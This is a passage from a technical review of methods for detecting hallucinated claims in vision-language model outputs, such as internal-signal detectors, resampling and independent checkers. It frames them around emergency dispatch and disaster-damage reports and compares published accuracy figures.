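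Models may miss dangers more because they overlook objects than because they reason badly. In *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of unsafe actions in the home, the rate of overlooked objects in minor incidents was 65.5% for Qwen3-VL-30B and 48.0% for GPT-5.1. Faulty reasoning became more common in the most severe incidents, reaching 17.2% for Qwen. If emergency reports follow the same pattern, clearer images would do more to reduce missed casualties than unnecessary ambulance dispatches.

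### When a description replaces the photograph

DispatchRAG decides from text alone, so any useful detail that the description omits is lost. *DamageArbiter* (Yang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough measure of this loss. The researchers used 2,556 street photos taken in Horseshoe Beach, Florida, after Hurricane Milton in 2024. Annotators had rated the damage in each photo as mild, moderate or severe. People and GPT-4o-mini each wrote descriptions of the photos, and the researchers trained models to predict the ratings.

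The best photo-only model was right 74.3% of the time. Text-only models were right 67.1% of the time with the human descriptions and 63.1% with GPT-4o-mini's. Even careful human descriptions seem to leave out details that matter for the rating, although the photo and text models also differed in design. The further four-point drop could come from hallucinations, omissions or both, since GPT-4o-mini had to keep to about 50 words. Adding its descriptions to the photos didn't help either, as accuracy was 72.4% with them and 72.6% for a photo-only model of matching design.

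DamageArbiter uses disagreement between two models as a warning. One model uses only the photo, and the other also uses GPT-4o-mini's description of it. They agreed on 2,041 photos, and for the other 515 a small classifier chose which model's rating to use. This raised accuracy to 75.9%. An error counted as overconfident if the wrong rating had a probability at least 0.4 above the right one. By this measure, 16.5% of DamageArbiter's errors were overconfident, compared with 70.6% for the photo-only model. Much of this drop is built into the method, because when the models agree, DamageArbiter reports the confidence of the second model, which made no overconfident errors. For those photos, the method changes the reported confidence but doesn't correct wrong ratings.

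When the two models make the same mistake, there is also no disagreement to warn of it. The published accuracies imply that between 230 and 423 of DamageArbiter's roughly 617 errors were on photos where the models agreed. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because at least 38% of the final ratings were wrong where the models disagreed, compared with at most 21% where they agreed. A service could send the 515 disputed photos to a person for review, but that person would not see the errors on the other photos.

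### Training a model to justify its ratings

A written justification might help a reader catch a bad rating. Zhang, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Towards reliable multimodal disaster severity assessment*, trained three small models to rate the damage in social media posts and explain the rating in 100 to 150 words. Qwen-VL-Max drafted the explanations used for training, and people checked them. Of the 129 test posts, 96 showed severe damage, so always answering "severe" would have been right 74.4% of the time.

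| Model | Accuracy before → after training | Rated too high | Rated too low | Break-even *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.6% → 78.3% | 24 → 16 | 10 → 12 | 12 |
| InternVL3-8B | 72.9% → 76.7% | 22 → 16 | 13 → 14 | 4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 75.2% → 74.4% | 23 → 17 | 9 → 16 | 2.5 |

Training made all three models less likely to exaggerate damage and slightly to considerably more likely to understate it. Zhang and colleagues recognise that understating damage is worse, and they count an error of two levels, such as rating severe damage as "little or none", as twice an error of one level. Training increases the total weighted error once *k* exceeds the value in the last column. The researchers tested only values of *k* between 1.25 and 2.5, so training never increased the total in their analysis. At a *k* of 5, two of the three models would have done better without training. The counts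 are small, so a few different posts could move these break-even points a long way.

A more basic problem with the explanations is that Qwen-VL-Max drafted them from a prompt that included the correct rating and asked why it applied. This teaches a model to argue for a given rating rather than work one out from the evidence. One photo shows a forest fire with no buildings or roads in view. The untrained Qwen model wrote that it could not determine the damage. The trained model chose "severe", the official label, saying the fire probably caused destruction "beyond the visible area". Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement. The rating may well be right, but the reason is an unsupported inference that a dispatcher could mistake for something visible in the photo.

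Better-rated explanations didn't always come with better decisions. The researchers then trained the models to prefer corrected explanations over rejected ones and tested them on 29 other posts. LLaVA rated 16 of them correctly, down from 22, while an AI judge's score for how useful its output would be to response teams rose from 4.14 to 4.17 out of 5. Tying each statement to a region of the image would give readers a firmer way to check it.

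### What recorded clips leave out

Every clip in the DispatchRAG test contains a crash, but a system in a moving car would first have to notice a crash among hours of ordinary driving. The annotators also judged from the video, without hospital records, who needed an ambulance. If someone walked away with internal bleeding, the test could count sending an ambulance as a mistake. The model and the annotators can't see some casualties because the video comes from a single forward camera, and they can't ask anyone at the scene whether people are trapped.

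The harm from sending a needless ambulance also changes during a shift. It is low when ten crews are free and high when the last one leaves, so no single *k* fits every call. Dispatchers can also do more than send or withhold an ambulance. *A predictive ambulance dispatch algorithm* (Ceklic, Tohira and colleagues, 2022) defines over-triage of a crash as sending an ambulance with lights and sirens when the injuries are minor. A service can respond to an uncertain report by sending one at normal speed. Tests with people are needed to learn how dispatchers would weigh a machine's advice against what a caller tells them.

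Equipment can fail in the field as well. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes a live trial run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Robots assessed 20 simulated casualties, a mix of volunteers and mannequins, and a hardware failure ruled out a further scenario. Partly because of sensor failures, the vision and sensor models alone reported only 55 of 180 possible findings, of which 25 were right. The team then added a network of expert rules to infer what the sensors had missed. One rule, for example, was that a leg amputation almost always causes severe bleeding. With the rules added, the robots reported 171 findings and got 96 right, but the number of wrong ones rose from 30 to 75. The contest did not penalise wrong findings, so filling the gaps raised the score. If the findings had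 gone into an incident report, a medic would have had to sort out those 75 errors at the scene.

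## Detecting errors from signals inside the model

A detector could help a medic facing 75 wrong findings decide which ones to check first. The detectors that need the least computation use numbers the VLM already computes while writing, so they need no second model and add almost no delay. But those same numbers can also produce the errors. If a model tends to report an ambulance at every crash, that tendency may also affect the score meant to flag the ambulance as an error.

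### How probable each word was

The simplest detector uses the probability that the model gave to the word it wrote. With *v* for the visual tokens, *x* for the instruction and *y*ₜ for the token at position *t*, the negative log-likelihood is

NLL(*y*ₜ) = −log p(*y*ₜ | *v*, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of 50% scores 1 and a word with a probability of 1% scores 6.6. A related detector computes the entropy over the whole vocabulary, which is high when many words could have come next. Both detectors need only the model's output probabilities.

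A word's probability is an unreliable sign of whether the word is true. "Car" may get a low probability only because "vehicle" would have done as well, while "ambulance" may get a high one in any crash report, even if the image shows no ambulance. *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) tested detectors on captions of COCO photos and found that negative log-likelihood (NLL) had an AUROC of only 59% to 64%, depending on the model.

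Output probabilities seem to work better for numbers. *Beyond Logit Lens* (Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on two models' answers to questions about images. On questions about counts, output probability scored 0.95 and 0.96 on mean average precision, a measure of ranking. The paper's own method, which compares the answer with the image, scored 0.89 for both models, and a random ranking would have scored 0.86 and 0.80. Probability may work well here because a number has few synonyms, so uncertainty about how many people are on a roof shows up directly in the probabilities.

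### Where the model's attention goes

Language models draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. In each layer of the network, several attention heads give every earlier token a weight, and each head's weights add up to 1. The earlier tokens include the image, the instruction and the words already written. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, add up the weights on the image in layers 5 to 18:

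SVAR(*y*ₜ) = (1/*H*) × Σₗ Σₕ Σᵢ *A*ₗₕ(*t*, *i*)

Here *A*ₗₕ(*t*, *i*) is the weight that head *h* in layer *l* gives to visual token *i* when the model produces word *t*, and *H* is the number of heads per layer. A low summed visual attention ratio (SVAR) suggests a hallucination. SVAR had an AUROC of about 74% on 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words in captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, do the reverse. Their prelim attention score adds up the model's attention weights on the words it has already written, by default in the first layer, and a high score suggests a hallucination. The score averaged an AUROC of 85% across three older models and two photo collections. They also tried a more direct test, which compares the model's prediction with its average prediction for the same text paired with other images. This test needs many extra runs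 of the model, and its best version averaged only 82%.

Both attention scores depend partly on a word's position in the text. PAS adds one more weight for each word already written, so it tends to rise as the text grows. SVAR tends to fall, because the attention weights must add up to 1 and a longer text can leave less for the image. A late word can therefore look suspicious regardless of what the image shows.

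Strong attention to the image doesn't guarantee that a word is true either. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 photos and found no systematic difference in attention to the image between real and hallucinated objects in layers 20 to 27. The SVAR result comes from earlier layers, so the two findings are compatible, but together they show that the choice of layers matters a great deal.

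The researchers suggest checking what the image patches the model attended to contain. A technique called the logit lens turns a patch into a word by applying the model's output step to the patch's internal vector. Patches showing a real suitcase became fragments such as "suit" and "lug", while a blurry patch behind an invented cell phone did not become "cell phone". When the researchers masked the attended patches, about two thirds of the hallucinations disappeared, which suggests that the model had misread something there. The rest remained, such as a microwave in a kitchen that had none. An invented ambulance could be either kind of error, since the model might misread a white van or might add an ambulance only because it expects one.

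### Whether any part of the image matches the word

Similarity detectors compare the internal vector of a written word with the vectors of the image patches using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Phukan and colleagues' Contextual Lens uses the highest similarity between the answer and any patch as its score. In one of their examples, a model describes someone's hair as green when the jacket is green. The logit lens accepts the answer because there is green in the picture. Contextual Lens gives it a low score because the vector for "green" also carries information about what the word describes.

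GLSim combines two similarities. Let *o* be the vector of the object word, *q* the vector of the last token of the instruction, which carries a summary of the scene, and *u*₁ to *u*ₖ the vectors of the *K* patches that the logit lens links most strongly to the word. Then

local = (1/*K*) × Σᵢ cos(*u*ᵢ, *o*)

global = cos(*q*, *o*)

GLSim = *w* × global + (1 − *w*) × local

A low score suggests a hallucination. For LLaVA, Park and Li found that 32 of the 576 patches and a *w* of 0.6 worked best. They combine the global and local parts because each misses different hallucinations. The global part misses an invented dining table at a birthday party because a table fits the scene, but the local part detects the error because no patch shows one. The local part misses an invented handbag that resembles a motorcycle's leather seat, but the global part detects the error because a handbag doesn't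 fit the scene. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUROC was 83.7% on COCO but only 72.6% on Objects365, which has 365 kinds of object.

On the flooded street, the local part would have to catch the invented ambulance, because an ambulance fits the scene. The invented second person would be harder to catch, because the patches showing the one real person also match the word "person". *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) points out that scores for the whole image can also fail when an invented word has weak links to many patches, because these add up to a high total. It instead requires a strong link to one specific region, which suits a car better than smoke or floodwater that covers most of the picture.

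### Predicting an error before the model writes

Instead of choosing a formula, researchers can train a small classifier, or probe, to recognise the internal states that precede errors. Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, do this before the model has written a single word. Their probe takes one vector **h** from inside the model and computes

*z*₁ = r(*W*₁**h** + *b*₁), *z*₂ = r(*W*₂*z*₁ + *b*₂), *z*₃ = r(*W*₃*z*₂ + *b*₃)

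*s* = σ(*W*₄*z*₃ + *b*₄)

The function r replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights *W* and *b*. The three intermediate vectors have 512, 256 and 128 numbers. The output *s* is the predicted risk that the answer will contain a hallucination.

The data were 10,000 image-question pairs from six existing benchmarks. Eight open models answered every question, and GPT-4 labelled each answer by comparing it with the correct one. Its labels matched the consensus of three human annotators on 97% of a sample of 200. The researchers trained the probes on 80% of the data and tested them on the rest. They tried vectors from the vision encoder, the last visual token inside the language model, and the last token of the question. The table gives the AUROC for each, with the last two taken from the language model's final layer.

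| Model | Vision encoder | Last visual token | Last question token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 67.4% | 59.6% | 93.5% |
| Molmo 7B | 68.3% | 68.7% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7% | 66.8% | 91.5% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 61.1% | 62.7% | 90.3% |
| Phi-4-VL 5.6B | 61.7% | 77.4% | 90.3% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 72.4% | 68.9% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 77.0% | 73.8% | 89.6% |
| FastVLM-7B | 68.3% | 70.3% | 61.4% |
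| Average | 69.4% | 68.5% | 87.3% |

These scores are high, but about two thirds of the questions were yes-or-no questions. By the last token of such a question, the model has computed nearly everything that determines its answer, so the probe is close to classifying an answer that already exists. Most of an incident report is still undetermined when the model reaches the end of the prompt.

The probes may also have learned which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. The researchers divided the questions into eight domains, and the average AUROC in every domain was lower than the overall 87.3%. It ranged from 86.3% for recognising attributes to 45.6%, slightly worse than guessing, for video and the order of events, a domain with only 170 questions. Part of the overall score therefore probably comes from recognising which domains produce more errors. Dispatch software would send the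 same instruction with every photo, which would remove that advantage.

A dispatcher also can't tell from a single score for the whole answer which claim is wrong. Kogilathota and colleagues suggest using the score to decide when to decline a risky request or pass the request to a stronger model. This would suit an emergency centre better than highlighting words, since the probe takes only 10 to 15 milliseconds.

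### A test against word position

Because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description, a detector could score well just by flagging late words. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether seven detectors do better than that. These were the six detectors above that score individual words, plus Internal Confidence, which takes the highest probability that the logit lens gives the object word in any patch and layer. Six open models, from LLaVA-1.5 to a small version of Gemma 4, described 5,000 COCO photos. The researchers used CHAIR to label the objects as real or hallucinated. They repeated the test on 5,000 photos from Objects365.

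The baseline scores an object only by the position of its first token in the caption, without using the image or the meaning of the text. The first two columns of numbers below are AUROCs averaged over the six models.

| Detector | COCO | Objects365 | Share of score change due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | 81.3% | 70.1% | 93% |
| PAS | 81.2% | 68.6% | 98% |
| GLSim | 79.5% | 71.4% | 67% |
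| Internal Confidence | 76.2% | 66.9% | – |
| Contextual Lens | 73.2% | 61.8% | 20% |
| Entropy | 71.9% | 64.4% | – |
| NLL | 70.3% | 63.9% | – |
| Word position | 79.7% | 66.0% | – |
| Word position divided by caption length | 80.5% | 66.5% | – |

On COCO, using a word's position in the caption to detect errors worked almost as well as the best of the seven detectors and better than five of them. For both LLaVA-1.5 models, position divided by caption length beat every detector. The best detectors led more clearly on Objects365, and some individual gains were larger than the averages show. With Qwen3-VL-8B on Objects365, for example, SVAR reached 71.5% and word position 56.8%.

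A detector could match the baseline without relying on position, so Chen and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the two. They took objects from the fifth sentence or later in LLaVA-1.5-13B's captions. First they removed all the sentences before the one with the object and computed its hallucination score again. Removal moves the object to the front, but it also takes away what the earlier sentences said. They therefore made a second version in which filler of similar length replaced those sentences, such as a remark that the composition is quite balanced. The filler takes away the meaning and leaves the object roughly where it was. The share due to position is then

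(drop after removal − drop after replacement) / drop after removal

Suppose removing the text before "ambulance" lowers the word's score by 1.0, and replacing that text lowers it by 0.1. Position then accounts for 90% of the drop. For SVAR (93%) and PAS, nearly all of the drop came from position. These percentages describe changes in score, not the share of correct detections that are due to position.

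Another test replaced the photo with a plain grey image and kept the original caption and labels. A detector that relies on the picture should then do no better than chance. NLL, entropy and Internal Confidence fell to chance or below, but SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance with LLaVA-1.5-13B. SVAR depended more on the image with Qwen3-VL-8B but lost some of that improvement with the newer Qwen3.5-9B, so the problem doesn't necessarily shrink with each new generation of models.

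The researchers then made position uninformative by asking the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first and the prominent objects afterwards. Hallucinations moved towards the front of the captions, and SVAR and PAS fell to near chance with LLaVA-1.5-13B on the same objects they had ranked well before. The similarity detectors and Internal Confidence now did better than the attention scores. The drop in SVAR and PAS was smaller for Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma 4.

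Combining detectors improved error detection. The researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the detectors' scores for 5,000 other COCO photos, adding the detectors in groups. They measured the result by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. On this measure, guessing would score about 0.23 for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

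| Signals used | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Word position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + NLL and entropy | 0.71 |

SVAR and PAS added almost nothing to position. NLL and entropy still added 0.05, although they were the weakest detectors by themselves. Overall, AUROC rose from 83% to 89%. The gains varied by model, and the last two groups added little for Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B. A service using such a combination would also need labelled examples to train it.

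The labels are the weakest part of this test, since most of the hallucinations CHAIR found in the *CLOSE* check were probably false alarms, even apart from the word "orange". In a further test, Chen and colleagues had Claude remove words that didn't refer to objects in the image, and the main patterns held. But Claude saw only the captions, so it couldn't correct cases where CHAIR had marked a real object as absent. For newer models, a detector's AUROC may partly measure how well it predicts CHAIR's mistakes.

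### Short reports with fixed fields

The fields of a M/ETHANE report come in a fixed order, so the number of casualties appears at about the same place whether it is right or wrong. A dispatcher therefore can't use its position to judge whether the number is correct. Position could still get a good AUROC over whole reports if the later fields are harder to fill in, but it would flag the same fields every time, which a warning printed on the form could do equally well.

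The small-objects-first result is the closest available evidence for such reports, because the order there is also set by something other than prominence. It suggests that SVAR and PAS would be much less useful, at least with older models, and that similarity and probability would be safer choices. A direct test would compare the same field across many reports. Word position should score close to 50% within one field, so a detector that scored higher would have to be using another signal.

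Researchers have mostly tuned these detectors on plain object words, and fixed fields also contain few of those. "Casualties: 2" depends on a number, and "Access: blocked from the north" depends on a relation between things. Phukan and colleagues tested counts, relations and visible text, but only in answers to single questions. When a claim has several important words, the detector also needs a rule for combining their scores. A detector that scores words can't flag the power line that the report omits, because there is no word to score.

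### How many of the flags are right

AUROC doesn't tell a dispatcher how often a flag is right, because that also depends on how many claims are false in the first place. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If π is the share of claims that are false, the precision of its flags is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.1(1 − π))

| For every 1,000 claims | 20% are false | 5% are false |
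|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 160 of 200 | 40 of 50 |
| True claims flagged | 80 of 800 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 160 / 240 = 67% | 40 / 135 = 30% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, and its flags become less reliable only because the model writing the reports makes fewer mistakes. The lower error rate is realistic, since about 5% of the things Qwen3-VL-8B described in the AMBER test were not in the images. At that rate, if each report made ten claims, 100 reports would carry 135 flags, of which 95 would be wrong. The flags would still save work, because checking the 135 flagged claims would find 40 of the 50 errors, while finding all 50 would mean checking all 1,000 claims.

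HALP's results show the same effect. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the probe for Gemma 3 12B caught 71% of the hallucinated answers, and 57% of its flags were right. Gemma hallucinated on about 11% of the questions, which implies that the probe wrongly flagged about 6% of the answers that weren't hallucinated. If Gemma hallucinated on only 5% of questions and the probe's catch rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 37% of its flags would be right. The 57% is also somewhat optimistic, because HALP chose the threshold on the test data.

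### Closed models and disaster images

Detectors that use attention scores, similarity scores or hidden-state probes need access to the model's internal computation. An emergency service can get this access by running an open model on its own computers, but not from a closed commercial model that returns only text. The company that runs the closed model could build such a detector itself. NLL and entropy can be computed for a closed model only if the provider returns token probabilities, and exact entropy requires probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

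One way around this is to have an open model read the closed model's report. Chen and colleagues tried a version of this with four open models. One model wrote a caption, and another, the reader, processed the same image and caption while Contextual Lens or GLSim examined its internal vectors. The results depended more on the reader than on the writer. Contextual Lens always did worst with Gemma 4 as the reader, and GLSim always did worst with Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers draw no strong conclusions from these results, and none of the writers was a closed model. If this approach also works on reports from closed models, a service could choose the reader that works best with its detector.

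None of these studies tested its detectors on a set of disaster images. Most used everyday photos, and the Princeton models had at most 13 billion parameters. Smoke and rubble could weaken the match between a word and its image patches even when the word is accurate, which would make similarity detectors raise more false alarms. Anyone with the weights of Diba and colleagues' fine-tuned models could compute every signal described here, so researchers could measure this effect on those models' captions, using the claim labels from GES.

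## Detecting errors by resampling and by independent checks

An emergency service that can't examine a model's internal signals because the model is closed can ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. It can also check each claim with another tool, such as a second model or an object detector. Both approaches work with any model that returns text, but the extra model calls make them slower and more expensive than reading a signal the model has already computed.

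### Measuring disagreement between answers

Models pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a high temperature, a model with strong evidence for an answer should keep giving it, while a model that is guessing should give several different ones. The wording will vary either way, so semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, as "one person is on the roof" and "there is a single person on the roof" do. With *P*(*C*ᵢ) for the share of answers in cluster *C*ᵢ,

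semantic entropy = −Σᵢ *P*(*C*ᵢ) × log₁₀ *P*(*C*ᵢ)

This is the discrete version, which only counts answers. Other versions weight each answer by its probability, which may not be available for closed models. With 15 answers, the score is 0 if they all mean the same thing and 1.18 if they all differ in meaning.

In *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) tested this on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each answered every question 15 times and grouped their own answers. The researchers discarded questions with a score above 0.3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 68.3%, with 499 questions remaining. (The paper's summary gives 63.8%, but combining its results for the two sets of questions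 gives 68.3%.)

| Model | Wrong answers discarded | Right answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 262 of 341 (77%) | 110 of 365 (30%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 161 of 319 (50%) | 46 of 387 (12%) |

GPT-4.1's answers varied less, so the filter discarded fewer right answers but also missed half of the wrong ones. If 5% of claims were false and these rates stayed the same, only 12% of GPT-4o's flagged claims and 18% of GPT-4.1's would be false.

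With GPT-4o, the procedure cost about $0.72 per question and took about six seconds when the calls ran in parallel. The 210 comparisons needed to group 15 answers accounted for $0.61 of that cost. Checking ten claims this way would cost about $7, but a smaller model could do the grouping for much less.

### Five more reports on the flooded street

RadFlag, a method for medical reports, uses the extra samples more directly. Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, define its score as the share of samples that differ in meaning from the original answer:

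RadFlag score = 1 − (samples that agree / all samples)

Suppose the model writes five more reports about the caller's photo, and the software flags every claim in the first report that fewer than half of the new ones repeat.

| Claim in the original report | Supported by the photo? | Samples that repeat it | RadFlag score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second person is on the roof | No | 2 of 5 | 0.6 | Yes |
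| An ambulance is on scene | No | 5 of 5 | 0 | No |
| A levee has failed | No | 1 of 5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Water covers the full width of the street | Yes | 2 of 5 | 0.6 | Yes |

The last flag is a false alarm. Water does cover the street, and the other three samples omit this detail but don't contradict it. This problem is probably worse for reports than for short answers, because a photo supports many true statements and no sample includes them all.

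Semantic entropy would give a different result for the second person. If three samples put one person on the roof and two samples put two people there, the entropy is 0.29, just under Wienholt and colleagues' cut-off of 0.3, so the error would be missed. They chose 0.3 because it is about a quarter of the maximum for 15 samples. For five samples, the maximum is 0.70 and the equivalent cut-off is 0.17, which would catch the error. The entropy would also be 0.29 if the original report had correctly put one person on the roof, because it measures how much the samples disagree, regardless of which answer the report contains. In that case, the RadFlag score would fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

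With only five samples, the result also depends heavily on chance. If the model adds the second person 40% of the time, at least three of five samples will repeat the error in 32% of cases, and the check will miss it. With 15 samples and the same majority rule, the check would miss it in 21% of cases. In Gautam and colleagues' tests, detection improved little beyond 10 to 15 samples.

Resampling might also help detect omissions. If four of the five samples mentioned a fallen power line and the original report didn't, the software could alert the dispatcher. RadFlag starts from the claims in the original report, so it would need an extra step to find omissions.

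### When every sample repeats the error

The ambulance passes because agreement between samples shows only that the model's answer is stable. An error that comes from language priors can be very stable, because the same expectation affects every sample. Wienholt and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 125 questions about what abnormality an image showed. It answered 31 consistently enough to pass the stricter cut-off, but only three of those answers were right. That is 9.7% accuracy, compared with 12.8% for all 125, so the filter didn't help on these questions.

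One possible remedy is to change the picture and see whether the answer changes. HEDGE is a framework for testing such methods. It rotates, shifts and rescales the image slightly, alters its colours and adds noise, then collects answers for both the original and the altered versions. One of its scores, vision-amplified semantic entropy, compares the two sets. Let *s* be the list of cluster shares for the original image and *s*′ the list for the altered ones. The score is the entropy of

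softmax(*s* + (*s* − *s*′))

where softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose that all five samples from the original photo include an ambulance. With simple counts and natural logarithms, the score is 0.19 if none of the five samples from altered photos includes one, and 0.50 if four of them do. The maximum for two clusters is 0.69. An answer that barely depends on the picture therefore looks more suspicious, as it should.

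However, if all ten samples include the ambulance, there is only one cluster and the score drops to zero. The hallucinations that recur most consistently would therefore go undetected. Small alterations to the image also leave large objects visible, so a stable answer about an ambulance could equally mean that the ambulance is real.

The benefit was small and uneven. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 500 questions about endoscopy images, the altered-image score reached an AUROC of 89.1%, compared with 87.6% for semantic entropy and 85.3% for RadFlag. On 451 radiology questions, all three scored about 76% in one comparable setting. Detection was usually hardest when the prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which is closer to a report than a one-word label is.

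Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, disturb only the part of the image that a phrase seems to describe. A separate model finds that region, and the VLM then writes its response again without a clear view of it. In the flood example, the software would obscure the spot where the ambulance is supposed to be. If the new report still included the ambulance, the claim probably didn't come from that part of the photo. The researchers' detector combines this signal with changes in how well the phrase matches the image. On a set of chest X-rays, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 85.1% to 90.2%. They warn that true statements about widespread or absent findings may also change very little. In an incident report, "There is no fire" would be an example.

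### Checking a whole report step by step

Liao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *UniVRSE*, avoid the problem of samples that don't mention a claim by turning each claim into a question. Applied to the flooded street, their procedure would be:

1. The VLM writes the report.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, splits the report into claims.
3. DeepSeek-V3 writes a question for each claim, with the claim as the expected answer. For the second person, it might be "How many people are on the roof?"
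4. The VLM answers each question ten times from slightly cropped, rotated or brightened versions of the photo, and ten times from noisy versions.
5. A small language model groups the answers by meaning.
6. The software computes the altered-image score and flags claims above a threshold set on other data.

Checking ten claims requires 200 answers from the VLM. Liao and colleagues don't report a price, but at the roughly $0.007 per answer that Wienholt and colleagues paid, they would cost about $1.50. Splitting the report, writing the questions and answering them must happen in sequence. If each step takes three seconds, with its calls running in parallel, the check would add around ten seconds. That delay seems acceptable for a report that helps decide which crews to send, as long as the dispatcher can already see the photo.

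Accuracy is the bigger problem. The researchers tested the procedure on reports that three medical VLMs, with 4 to 7 billion parameters, wrote about two sets of chest X-rays. The table gives the AUROC for individual claims, averaged over the three models.

| Method | CheXpertPlus | IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|
| UniVRSE | 61% | 74% |
| Semantic entropy | 59% | 71% |
| RadFlag | 57% | 66% |
| Comparison with other VLMs' answers | 55% | 62% |
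| Average entropy of the words | 55% | 51% |

UniVRSE did best on both sets, but 61% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. DeepSeek-V3 also produced the reference labels by comparing claims with a radiologist's report, without seeing the X-ray. Mistakes in those labels would tend to move every score towards 50%.

Resampling may work better or worse on street photos than on X-rays. X-rays come in a few standard views, and their reports cover much the same organs each time. Phone photos vary far more in angle, distance and content, which could make correct answers less stable and cause more false alarms. But general models have been trained on many images of cars and houses, so they should need less guesswork with these than a small medical model does with a lung. A test on disaster photos could use the same procedure, with facts from Diba and colleagues' captions as the reference.

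### A checker that makes different mistakes

A different VLM could answer the questions in step 4, and one answer per claim would be far cheaper than 20. At the same price per answer, ten checks would cost about $0.07. However, in the table, comparing the report with other VLMs' answers worked less well than resampling the same model. Liao and colleagues found that the comparison gets much worse when the checking model is weaker than the writer, so a checker has to be good at the task as well as independent.

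Company names are a poor guide to how independent two models are. Suppose a writer invents an ambulance in 10 of 100 crash photos that show none, and a checker, asked separately, also sees one in 10 of the same 100. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about one photo, and the checker would catch nine of the ten inventions. If the same misleading scenes fooled both models, they might both be wrong on eight photos, and the checker would catch only two. The checker's error rate is 10% in both cases, so that number alone is little help in judging how useful the checker is. Researchers could measure the overlap directly by running both models on crash photos with the ambulance edited out.

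Mickus and colleagues had Gemma 3 27B look for errors in texts from five models, including itself, and it rated its own texts as less likely to contain hallucinations. This could be bias towards its own writing, but Gemma was also by far the largest of the five and may have made fewer errors. Its labels matched at least one human annotator's for 54% of its own texts, within the range of 46% to 57% for the other four models. The mistakes that all ten models made on airplanes without engines are a stronger reason to worry about shared errors.

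An object detector is a more independent checker. It doesn't continue a text, so an earlier sentence about a crash can't bias it toward finding an ambulance, although it may still have learned which objects appear together in photos. Its main limit is its vocabulary. A detector trained on COCO's 80 kinds of object could count the people on the porch roof and catch the invented second person, but it would have the same gaps as CHAIR and might label a real ambulance as a truck. Newer detectors such as OWL-ViT and GLIP accept a written description of what to look for, and Gautam and colleagues list them among the tools for verifying claims. None of these studies measured how well these detectors find emergency objects, such as a fallen power line or a car with only its roof above water.

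A detector's failure to find something is also only weak evidence that it is absent. If a report correctly mentions a fallen power line and the detector misses it, software that deletes unconfirmed claims would remove the most important warning in the report. Software should instead show the dispatcher the claim and the failed check, at least for hazards and casualties. It could also return the detector's result to the model so that the model can correct the report, but in the test with missing airplane engines, models sometimes kept a wrong answer even after receiving the correct detector result.

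### A public contest for error detectors

The largest public comparison of these approaches is SHROOM-Visions 2026, in which 27 teams submitted systems. Each system received an image, a question and a written answer, and had to mark the exact characters that were wrong and name the type of error. The answers were in English, French, Italian and Chinese. Vázquez and colleagues ranked the systems on three measures. Correlation compares the system's probability for each character with the share of annotators who marked it. A stricter version also requires the system to name the right type of error. Overlap divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. All three measures are 1 for a perfect match.

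The best systems in each language averaged 0.58 on correlation, 0.46 on the stricter version and 0.51 on overlap. The table shows selected teams' correlation and overlap scores, averaged over the four languages.

| Team | Approach | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| vroom-vroom | Fine-tuned VLMs that put tags around faulty passages | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| TÜRKSAT | Several VLM judges, and smaller VLMs trained on their verdicts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
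| eye-be-am | Prompting without any training | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| USP | A trained detector that never sees the image | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Baseline | Marking nothing | 0.19 | 0.19 |

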